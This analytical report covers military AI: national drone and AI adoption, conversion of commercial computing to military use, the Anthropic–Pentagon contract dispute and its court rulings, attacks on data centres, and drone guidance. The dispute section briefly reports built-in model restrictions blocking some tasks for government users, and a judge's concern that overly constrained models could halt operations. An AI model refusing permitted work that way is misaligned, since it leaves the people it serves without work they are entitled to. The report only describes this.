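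These records are better evidence than doctrine because somebody had to choose a supplier and commit money. But they omit the most secret contracts, a count of awards is a poor guide to their value, and a purchase does not prove that a unit can use what it bought. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) draws on dozens of articles by Chinese officers and defence researchers, who complained of poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing. Ferguson sees China as the most obvious beneficiary of AI-guided drones because it dominates their manufacture and has fewer old weapons programmes to protect, but he adds that it lacks combat data, having fought no war since 1979. He overstates China's freedom from institutional obstacles. Xi has removed many senior commanders in corruption cases, and in January 2026 the authorities put his top general, Zhang Youxia, under investigation.

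### Ukraine, Russia, Israel and France

Ukraine lets front-line units decide much of what they get. In 2024 it became the first country to make uncrewed systems a separate branch of its forces. Units earn points for confirmed hits that they film, and can spend them on drones and other equipment in an online market, so money moves towards designs that work. By Ferguson's account, manufacturers now revise their products within weeks and make 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. At that rate, Ukraine would take 15 to 30 days to make the 300,000 drones that the Pentagon planned in December 2025 to acquire by 2027. Ukraine's numbers come largely from its own officials and include many small, short-range machines, but that doesn't account for such a wide gap.

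Russia has relied on central direction and long production runs. It adopted an Iranian attack drone, moved production to a state-backed plant in Tatarstan and expanded it year after year. In 2024 its defence ministry founded Rubicon, a centre that tests drone tactics, trains crews and hunts Ukrainian drone operators. Ferguson places Russia last among the major powers, with weak chips, few data centres and an exodus of about a million people after the 2022 invasion. Its AI industry is weak, but Rubicon indicates that a rigid army can copy an organisational idea when the enemy is using that idea to kill its soldiers.

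Israel's signals intelligence corps picks gifted conscripts at 18, and many later start technology companies that sell to the state. The defence ministry set up an administration for AI and autonomy in early 2025. Israel also rents computing power from American firms. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on the company's servers.

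France, a middle power, wants to avoid that kind of dependence. Its defence ministry created an AI agency in 2024 and ordered a supercomputer for classified work. It has since signed a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris developer whose models the armed forces can run on French-controlled equipment. This gives France independence on a small scale, with an agency budget of a few hundred million euros a year.

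### Companies own most of the computing

Four American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, announced plans in early 2026 to invest about $650 billion that year, most of it in data centres. The Pentagon requested $46 billion for an AI infrastructure project that MeriTalk describes as lasting several years. Even if Congress had granted all of it at once, the four companies' planned investment would have been about 14 times as large. In China, Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years from 2025.

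*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, uses a database of about 500 AI supercomputers. Companies' share of the computing power in the database rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. About three-quarters of the total was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The database covers only part of the world's machines, and Chinese owners have grown more secretive, so the national shares are less certain than the trend towards company ownership.

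Comparing countries' AI power therefore mostly means comparing their commercial companies. Hegseth's strategy relies on such companies, and he plans to draw on "hundreds of billions" of private investment through partnerships. He has also asked Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, whose companies sell to the Pentagon, to help direct a study of future warfare. A government can change suppliers, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic, but it then needs another company with a model of similar quality. The United States has several such companies, while most countries have none.

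### Does an early lead last?

One school holds that whoever gets ahead in AI will stay ahead. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that AI systems able to do AI research would speed up their own improvement, so even a small lead would grow. With a wide enough lead, a state could design weapons and defences its rival could not counter. A lead of a year or two, perhaps even of months, might then be decisive. Aschenbrenner points to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with better sensors and guided weapons destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own.

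The example supports his argument less than it seems to. Stephen Biddle argued in "Victory Misunderstood" (1996) that technology alone cannot explain the result. Iraqi units prepared their positions badly and failed to post proper warning, and coalition crews were skilled enough to exploit each error. The coalition had also trained with its equipment for years.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that whether a state can adopt an innovation depends on its cost and on how much the armed forces must change to use it. Britain, for example, had the first aircraft carriers and, in 1918, the most experience with them. But the American and Japanese navies gained more from carriers because they learned to build fleets around them, while the Royal Navy used them mainly to support battleships. In a 2018 article on AI, Horowitz argued that a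 lead based on commercial software would be short because rivals can buy or copy it, though purely military applications might give a longer lead.

In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe extend the argument, maintaining that general-purpose technologies such as AI change armed forces through many applications over a long period. Electric light and signalling reached warships in the late nineteenth century, but radio, fire control and radar did not transform naval combat until the Second World War. Countries benefit more from a broad civilian industry in the technology and enough ordinary engineers to apply it than from a spectacular laboratory result.

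Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the second school. The United States has the leading AI companies, yet Ukraine, which has no comparable industry, fields far more drones and changes them faster. When Marks visited an American special forces group in Alabama, its soldiers were using six to eight drone systems, each requiring different skills, and asked for one or two. Defense One (2026) warned in May that even with a full budget, the Pentagon would still have to fit thousands of machines into a joint force, and that it had not settled the rules for using them. The leadership of military AI has also been unsettled for years. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon began merging its AI centre, its data office, Project Maven and other bodies into one office in late 2021, and Hegseth reorganised again in January 2026. His strategy describes adoption rates as "decisive variables".

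Leads in AI models have also been brief. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Ferguson judges that China's AI industry is approaching parity with America's. Hegseth's 30-day rule makes sense only if a model loses much of its value within months.

Ukraine changed its way of fighting in about three years, which partly counts against Ding and Dafoe's view that such changes take decades. They could fairly answer that Ukraine has mastered one family of weapons, built largely from imported civilian parts, and has not remade its whole force. But a government facing invasion can clearly speed up the process somewhat. Maven also spread fairly quickly through the American forces. In both cases, early adopters gathered combat data that latecomers cannot buy, although data on drone fighting may become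 outdated as quickly as the drones.

None of this refutes Aschenbrenner's claim, which is about AI that improves itself. According to Ferguson, Anthropic warned in June 2026 that its models might be nearing a level of self-improvement that people could not manage. If research speeds up enough, a lead in models could start to grow instead of shrinking. Turning that lead into military power would still require factories, supply lines, training and commanders' decisions, which have so far been the slow steps. AI might speed up these steps too, for instance by designing production lines or running simulated exercises, but the American experience of the past two years shows little sign of this yet. On present evidence, the adoption theory explains who is stronger today, and the early-lead theory is a serious conjecture about the next few years.

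### Is it an arms race?

American officials call the competition an arms race. Hegseth's strategy mentions "the AI arms race", and at its launch he accused the Pentagon of running "a peacetime science fair" while adversaries ran a "wartime arms race", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*. The phrase helps anyone seeking funding, as Japan's computer programme helped DARPA in 1982.

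Scholars usually reserve the term "arms race" for rivals that build up their arms at an abnormal rate, each in response to the other. Britain and Germany did this with battleships before 1914. Paul Scharre applied this definition in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and found that military spending on AI was too small a share of defence budgets to qualify. He still thought competition might push states to field unsafe systems.

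Russia and Ukraine now meet the test in their use of drones. Each side is multiplying its drone production and adapting to the other's changes. For example, both began flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable because radio links were being jammed.

The case that the United States and China are in an arms race is weaker. The American request for 2027 sought an abnormally large increase, but Congress has not funded it, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran prompted it as much as Chinese purchases did. China's announced defence budget has grown steadily by about 7 per cent a year since 2022, though it leaves out some military spending and does not list AI spending separately. The two governments are certainly watching each other and buying in response. For now this is a military rivalry within a much larger commercial one, but it could become an arms race in uncrewed weapons if funding follows.

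## How quickly can commercial computing be turned to military use?

Companies own most of the world's AI computing, so a government that suddenly wanted much more of it for a war would have to get it from them. *Conversion time* is how long it takes to turn a civilian capability into a usable military one. For AI, conversion involves four separate jobs, some of which take days and others years.

| Job | What it involves | Estimated time |
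|---|---|---|
| Reassigning a data centre | Stopping civilian work, loading military data and software | Days |
| Adapting an existing model | Further training on military material | Days to weeks |
| Clearing it for secret networks | Vetting the supplier, isolating the equipment, testing the model | Weeks to months for a cleared supplier, a year or more for a new one |
| Changing how forces work | Rewriting procedures, retraining staff, connecting other equipment | Years |

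No government publishes figures for how long these jobs take, and the estimates here come from individual cases. The jobs can overlap. For example, officers can practise on an unclassified model while engineers prepare the classified one. But clearance and new working methods take longest, so they determine how soon the military can use the system.

### A training run in 29 days

In a commercial data centre, scheduling software assigns chips to jobs, and the operator can stop one job and start another in minutes. Moving in military data, setting up secure accounts and finding capacity elsewhere for displaced customers might take several days. A model with 70 billion weights, however, takes up 140 gigabytes when stored at two bytes per weight, and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second line in about two minutes.

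Suppose a government takes over a site with 100,000 chips to train a large new model. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of their top speed, a share engineers call *utilisation*. The site then delivers:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

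A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs above this size. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take 290 days, and with 100,000 chips at half the utilisation, it would take 58 days. These estimates exclude the time needed to collect data, repeat failed runs and test the result.

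A computing cluster can switch from commercial to military work without any change visible from outside. A cluster that stops training a shopping assistant and starts training a targeting model stays in the same building, draws about the same power and gives off about the same heat. New guards or a secure annex might reveal the switch, but they are required by secrecy rules rather than by the computing itself.

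Running a trained model is even easier to hide. A model needs about two operations per weight to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. One per cent of the same site's computing capacity, at 10 per cent utilisation, could therefore run a 70-billion-weight model at about 700,000 tokens a second. An intelligence agency could summarise large numbers of intercepted messages at that rate, and the work would be hidden among the commercial traffic.

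In 2010 the US Air Force's research laboratory in Rome, New York, finished the Condor Cluster, a supercomputer built from 1,760 PlayStation 3 consoles together with ordinary servers and graphics chips. When the project began, the consoles cost about $400 each and comparable equipment about $10,000. The laboratory used Condor to process radar and satellite images. It performed some 500 trillion operations a second, about half of what a single H100 chip performs at the lower precision common in AI.

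The US Air Force Research Laboratory completed Condor, a supercomputer built from PlayStation 3 consoles, about four years after the console went on sale. In April 2010 Sony issued an update that stopped owners from installing other operating systems, so the laboratory could no longer count on buying usable replacements. Drone makers depend on civilian parts in a similar way. A cloud data centre is much easier to turn to military use, because its operator already rents the chips to customers who run their own programs.

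### Adapting a model that already exists

Few armed forces need to train a large model from scratch, because they can *fine-tune* a finished one by continuing its training on a smaller set of specialised examples. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens of military text, or several thousand books' worth, therefore takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. Sixty-four of the chips in the example would finish in under five hours. Preparing the text and testing the model would take longer, which is why the estimate is in weeks.

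Chinese military researchers have adapted an American model for military use. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024), by James Pomfret and Jessie Pang, describes how six researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, built a model called ChatBIT. They started from a 13-billion-weight version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, and added about 100,000 records of military dialogue. ChatBIT answered questions on military subjects, and the researchers hoped to use it later for planning and command decisions.

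Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban once someone had downloaded the model. Meta called the use unauthorised and said a single outdated model mattered little compared with China's spending on AI. Within days it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

China now has strong open-weight models of its own. By February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco was showing a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek's technology. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University later claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. American export rules limit which chips China can buy, but they do not remove models that have already been downloaded.

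A research paper and a manufacturer's display are poor evidence that any unit uses these systems, but they do show that adapting commercial computing to military use takes few resources. Good military data is harder to get, as Chinese officers have complained.

### Clearance and new routines

To run its model on a secret network, which has no ordinary connection to the internet, a company needs cleared staff, approved buildings and equipment that the government trusts. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before a Pentagon security agency granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Microsoft told Bloomberg in 2024 that it had spent 18 months preparing an isolated version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies, which still had to test and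 approve it.

A supplier's later models can reach military use faster than its first. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version of Anthropic's Claude on tasks like those it would be used for, then compare its behaviour with earlier results and with people's answers. Hegseth's 30-day rule is plausible only for companies that have already been through the longer process.

New working methods take even longer to adopt. An intelligence cell has to decide who may act on a model's answer, who checks it and what happens when the network fails. Staff need training, and older equipment must be able to accept the model's output. Project Maven began nine years before its successor was used on a large scale against Iran, and even Ukraine, fighting for survival, took about three years to reorganise around drones. Commanders can move faster by skipping checks, but the strike on the school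 in Minab is a reminder of the harm that could result.

### Car factories and centrifuges

American car makers carried out the best-known conversion of civilian industry to war production during the Second World War. Ford began building its Willow Run plant near Detroit in the spring of 1941 to make B-24 bombers. The first complete aircraft came out in the second half of 1942, and the plant did not reach a rate of one an hour until 1944. Car makers ended civilian production in February 1942 and had to clear out machinery designed for car bodies. Anyone near the factories could see the conversion, and finished bombers stood on the airfield at Willow Run.

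Uranium enrichment is a closer comparison because the same machines can serve civilian and military purposes. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235. Most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. Centrifuges can keep enriching civilian material until it reaches that level. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, said Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days. Iran would then have needed months, or by some estimates more than a year, to build a working weapon. Similarly, a military that trained a model in 29 days would still have to build a force that could fight with it.

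Uranium leaves physical evidence. In January 2023 international inspectors at Iran's Fordow plant found that operators had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without declaring it. Samples then showed particles enriched to almost 84 per cent. Inspectors can't take a comparable sample from a chip to learn whether it ran calculations for a bank or an army last month, which makes a treaty on AI harder to write.

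### What governments can demand from companies

The simplest way for a government to influence technology companies is through contracts. It chooses its suppliers, sets the terms and can require its contractors to avoid a product. Even rich technology companies value large orders and the approval that comes with secret work.

The US government could plausibly use emergency powers to obtain time on existing chips. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Presidents Trump and Biden both used it for medical supplies in the Covid-19 pandemic. No court has decided whether it could force a developer to make a different model, without the restrictions the developer has chosen. The president's powers are limited even in wartime. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President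 Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills to keep them running.

China's legal powers are broader. Firms already have to assist state intelligence work, and a 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian facilities and equipment once it has ordered a defence mobilisation. Officials can also put pressure on firms informally. In 2020 regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. A Chinese developer that refused an army contract could expect little help from the courts, which answer to the Communist Party.

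### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms permitted work that most customers could not do, including the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

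That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the ban on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He wrote that the ban on surveillance was needed because AI made things possible that existing law had not been written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

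The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what its forces may do, and that a supplier that adds its own limits gains a say in military operations without answering to voters. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, also feared that a restriction could disrupt an operation in progress. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officials would need to call the company in real time for an exception to either ban.

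Matters got worse in January when, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Michael wrote that the question raised concern that the company might disable its software. Media reports in the court file identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as Maduro's capture. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

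Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would label it a *supply chain risk*, a supplier whose products might endanger military systems. He might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

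Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. American forces attacked Iran the following day, reportedly with Claude still running inside Maven.

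Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but the two sides reached no deal. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered units to remove Claude within 180 days, a period that ended in early September. On 25 September the Associated Press still described the Pentagon as free to "continue to remove" it (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon found another supplier within hours, but removing Claude from military software took months at least.

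#### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court. The first, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers a wider range of conduct by "any person".

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a risk. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. By the time of her ruling, the government had largely dropped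 its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use.

The evidence on that point favours the company. Anthropic delivers a fixed model that it can't alter, switch off or observe once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and its usage limits there existed only as written terms. Lin also noted that the government had continued to work with the company, citing news reports that the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in April. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

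The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the war. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas held that the law does not require a bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Even without a remote switch, the company shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause operations to fail. He also found that Hegseth had acted because of a contract term, not the company's opinions.

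Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Katsas was right that a supplier can change how later versions behave, but this is true of every supplier. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect. A company that signs an "any lawful use" clause can still train its model, deliberately or by accident, to refuse a task. Testing each version protects against this better than relying on the clause.

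The Pentagon's stronger argument is about planning. A commander who is unsure whether a contract permits a mission cannot safely build that mission around the product, whatever the supplier's motives. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides had disagreed over whether the terms barred Claude from an operation under way abroad. The court also noted that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing some tasks for government users. The best-documented case involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve it.

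In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the Pentagon in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects, however, to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. This distinction is sensible, and it justifies the Pentagon buying from another supplier. It does much less to justify Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

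Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, while Lin's order blocks the wider bans. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. It argues that American companies otherwise risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said it would probably agree. The article cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court overturned rulings for the executive. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said in August that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's decision.

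Congress could settle part of the question. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) describes wording in a July defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from labelling a domestic company a supply chain risk because it declined contract terms.

### When a data centre becomes a target

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war on Iran began, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed that drones directly hit two in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. The strikes disrupted about 60 of Amazon's services in the region. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, lists banking and payments among the affected activities. The Uptime Institute, which studies data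 centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

Amazon's own statements leave no serious doubt about the damage, but Iran's reason for the strikes is less certain. *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* reports a statement by the Revolutionary Guard that it targeted the Bahrain site because of American military work there. The US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but the military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its operations. Amazon has data centres in many countries, so the military could use its cloud without relying on the three damaged buildings.

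The law of war protects civilian property, but a building can lose that protection. The usual test comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified it, though most governments accept this part as binding custom. A building is a lawful target if it meets two conditions:

- By its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes an effective contribution to military action.
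- Its destruction or capture would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A data centre that runs targeting software for a current campaign would probably meet the first condition. One that trained a general model an army might adopt next year has a much weaker link to the fighting. Ownership does not decide whether a site meets the condition, since a private company can host military work and a government site can handle pensions. The United States also treats objects that help sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports that pay for it, as meeting the condition. This wider reading could expose a great deal of commercial computing to attack, and many other states reject it.

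Cloud computing complicates the second condition because an operator can move a job to another site within minutes. If the military work continues elsewhere, destroying the building achieves little. An attacker therefore needs recent information about what is running in the building and, when in doubt, must treat a normally civilian building as civilian.

The rules on precautions and excessive civilian harm apply even when the target is lawful. The expected harm should include harm to staff in the building and, in the view of many lawyers, foreseeable effects further away, such as a hospital losing its records. Iran needed a separate legal justification for using force on the territory of the Emirates and Bahrain. It has published no evidence that the three sites were doing military work on 1 March, so it has not shown that the strikes were lawful.

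States must also keep their military equipment away from civilians as far as feasible. The government-owned data centres in the Pentagon's budget request would be more obvious targets than a shared commercial site, but an attack on one would be less likely to stop a city's card payments.

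## How do autonomous and robotic weapons spread?

Iran has been under sanctions for decades and, like most countries, cannot build a modern fighter aircraft, but it made the drones that damaged Amazon's data centres. A fighter needs special alloys, an engine industry, long runways and pilots who train for years, so most air forces buy from a handful of suppliers whose governments can refuse a sale. Ballistic missiles have spread more widely, but they need large rocket motors and precise guidance, and exporting governments watch for orders of both.

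Small drones grew out of consumer electronics. The pilot of a *first-person-view* (FPV) drone flies it by watching its camera feed through goggles or on a screen. The Christian Science Monitor reports that civilian enthusiasts first flew these drones in races. Hobbyists therefore created a market for the motors, batteries, cameras and chips before armies wanted them.

The software spreads even more easily. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian engineers adapt free, public programs for recognising objects, and soldiers learn to use the adapted software in 30 minutes to a day. A maker can load working software onto another thousand drones at almost no cost. Stealing an enemy's software is harder. CSIS reports that an adversary can reproduce a drone's hardware within weeks, but encryption slows attempts to extract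 its software.

War shortens the time between a failure and a new design. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, traces this process in Ukraine. In spring 2022 Ukrainian soldiers spotted Russian columns with Chinese Mavic camera drones. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers, and the Ukrainians added amplifiers and better antennas. Armed FPV drones arrived in early 2023, and within a year jammers had shrunk from several tonnes to something a soldier could carry. Russia similarly takes existing AI tools, tries them in combat and expands those that work, according to Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026).

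### Output and price

President Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). That is about 27,000 a day, more than the 10,000 to 20,000 that Ferguson gives. Zelensky wants foreign investment, so he has good reason to give a high figure. Planned purchases are better evidence, and they are close to his figure. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Ukraine set aside around €30 billion in 2026 to buy 9 million drones.

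Those two numbers give an average price of about €3,300. Yet many of the small drones over the front cost several hundred dollars each, according to Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). The average is probably higher because the budget also pays for heavy bomber drones and long-range drones. Ukraine made about 300 long-range drones a day in August and planned to reach 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

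Russia's main long-range drone is the Geran-2, its version of the Iranian Shahed 136, which can reportedly fly up to 2,000 kilometres. Common estimates put its price at $20,000 to $50,000, while one Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million. In February 2026 Russia launched 5,059 long-range drones at civilian targets in Ukraine, an average of 181 a night, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.

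### How many casualties do drones cause?

Ukraine's defence ministry counts 302,000 Russian casualties from Ukrainian drones between 1 January and 25 October 2026, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The ministry owns ArmyInform and wants to show allies that their money works. The ministry says that every strike is on video and that Brave1, the government's defence technology agency, verifies each one. These checks guard against invented hits, but a video may not show how badly a soldier was hurt or whether another drone had already hit him. Units also earn points for confirmed hits, which gives them a reason to overclaim.

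The most repeated estimate of the drones' share of casualties, from Kostiuk and colleagues, is that it rose from under 10 per cent in 2022 to 70 to 80 per cent by 2025. They cite an interview with one man, Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who commands a platoon of drone operators. He knows his part of the front but has no obvious way of measuring the drones' share elsewhere.

By Ukraine's own totals, drones caused roughly 69 per cent of Russian losses in June 2026. Euromaidan Press puts all Russian losses that month at about 39,300, and the ministry attributes 27,072 casualties to drones. The resulting share is close to the captain's estimate and well below the "up to 90%" that the same Euromaidan Press article claims for FPV drones alone. Ukrainian figures for Russian losses usually exceed open-source counts, but the share could still be about right if both totals are too high by a similar proportion.

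*Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a higher figure from Mykhailo Fedorov, who promoted drones as defence minister and now calls for an "Army of Robots". He claims that drones carry out 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. This figure counts strikes rather than casualties, and a glide bomb counts as one strike however many people it kills.

If Ukraine made 10 million drones a year, it would have made about 8.2 million in the period of the ministry's count, or 27 for each Russian casualty. At $500 each, those 27 would cost $13,500, though many of the drones watched the enemy, carried supplies, attacked vehicles or were still in storage. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces and competes with other branches for money, puts the cost of eliminating one Russian soldier at under $1,000, according to RBC-Ukraine's *"Мадяр" назвав вартість ліквідації одного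 окупанта для України*. His figure can't include the cost of the whole drone effort.

### Jamming and terminal guidance

An FPV drone normally depends on two radio signals, one carrying pictures to the pilot and the other carrying commands back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, so the picture breaks up and the drone drifts off course or crashes. The signals are most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres, because the jammer is often on or near the target and hills and trees block a low-flying drone's signal.

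One solution is to replace the drone's radio link with a trailing fibre-optic cable. Ukraine experimented with the idea first, but Russia was quicker to mass-produce these drones, starting in late 2024. Kostiuk and colleagues put the usual range of the Russian models at 10 to 25 kilometres. The cable makes them heavier, slower and harder to fly.

The other solution is *terminal guidance*, onboard software that steers a drone to its target in the last stretch of flight, even if the radio link fails. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and the software looks for the same object in each new picture and steers towards it. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to the focus tracking in an ordinary camera. Simple versions follow a patch of pixels and can lose a truck that drives into shadow, while newer ones recognise the truck. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells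 a guidance module for roughly $70.

Terminal guidance steers a drone to its target, but a person still chooses that target. The American research group ISW found in June 2025 that such drones still needed an operator to identify the target. Some programs also mark possible targets on the screen, in combat from an average of about a kilometre away. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a person, but not a soldier from a civilian or a Russian from a Ukrainian. A drone whose pilot has selected the target is not an autonomous weapon system in the usual sense.

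If the link to the pilot fails when a drone's guidance takes over, nobody can call off the attack, even if a soldier raises his hands or a family car stops beside the target. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and two kilometres in 72, so the time without human control grows the further from the target guidance takes over. Artillery crews have a similar problem, because they can't recall a shell.

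AI-guided drones were still rare in 2024, when Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them while its total drone output was nearly 2 million. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI guidance in short-range FPV drones to 2025. In spring 2026, fixed-wing drones with similar software began hitting Russian supply convoys in a zone extending about 240 kilometres behind the front.

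### Does guidance raise the hit rate?

CSIS, The Christian Science Monitor, the Kyiv Independent and RBC-Ukraine, which relays a report in *Le Monde*, have all published hit rates. The figures themselves come from people with a stake in drones:

| Without guidance | With guidance | Who supplied the figure | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–50%, or as low as 10% for new pilots | about 80% (a forecast) | A Ukrainian official, July 2024 | Represents a government that was promoting AI drones |
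| 10–20% | 70–80% | Ukrainian officers and drone makers interviewed for CSIS | The makers sell such systems |
| 20% | 80% | Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of The Fourth Law, for one brigade | Sells the module |
| not stated | 10 hits in the first 10 launches | A test of The Fourth Law's module | Results that help to sell it |

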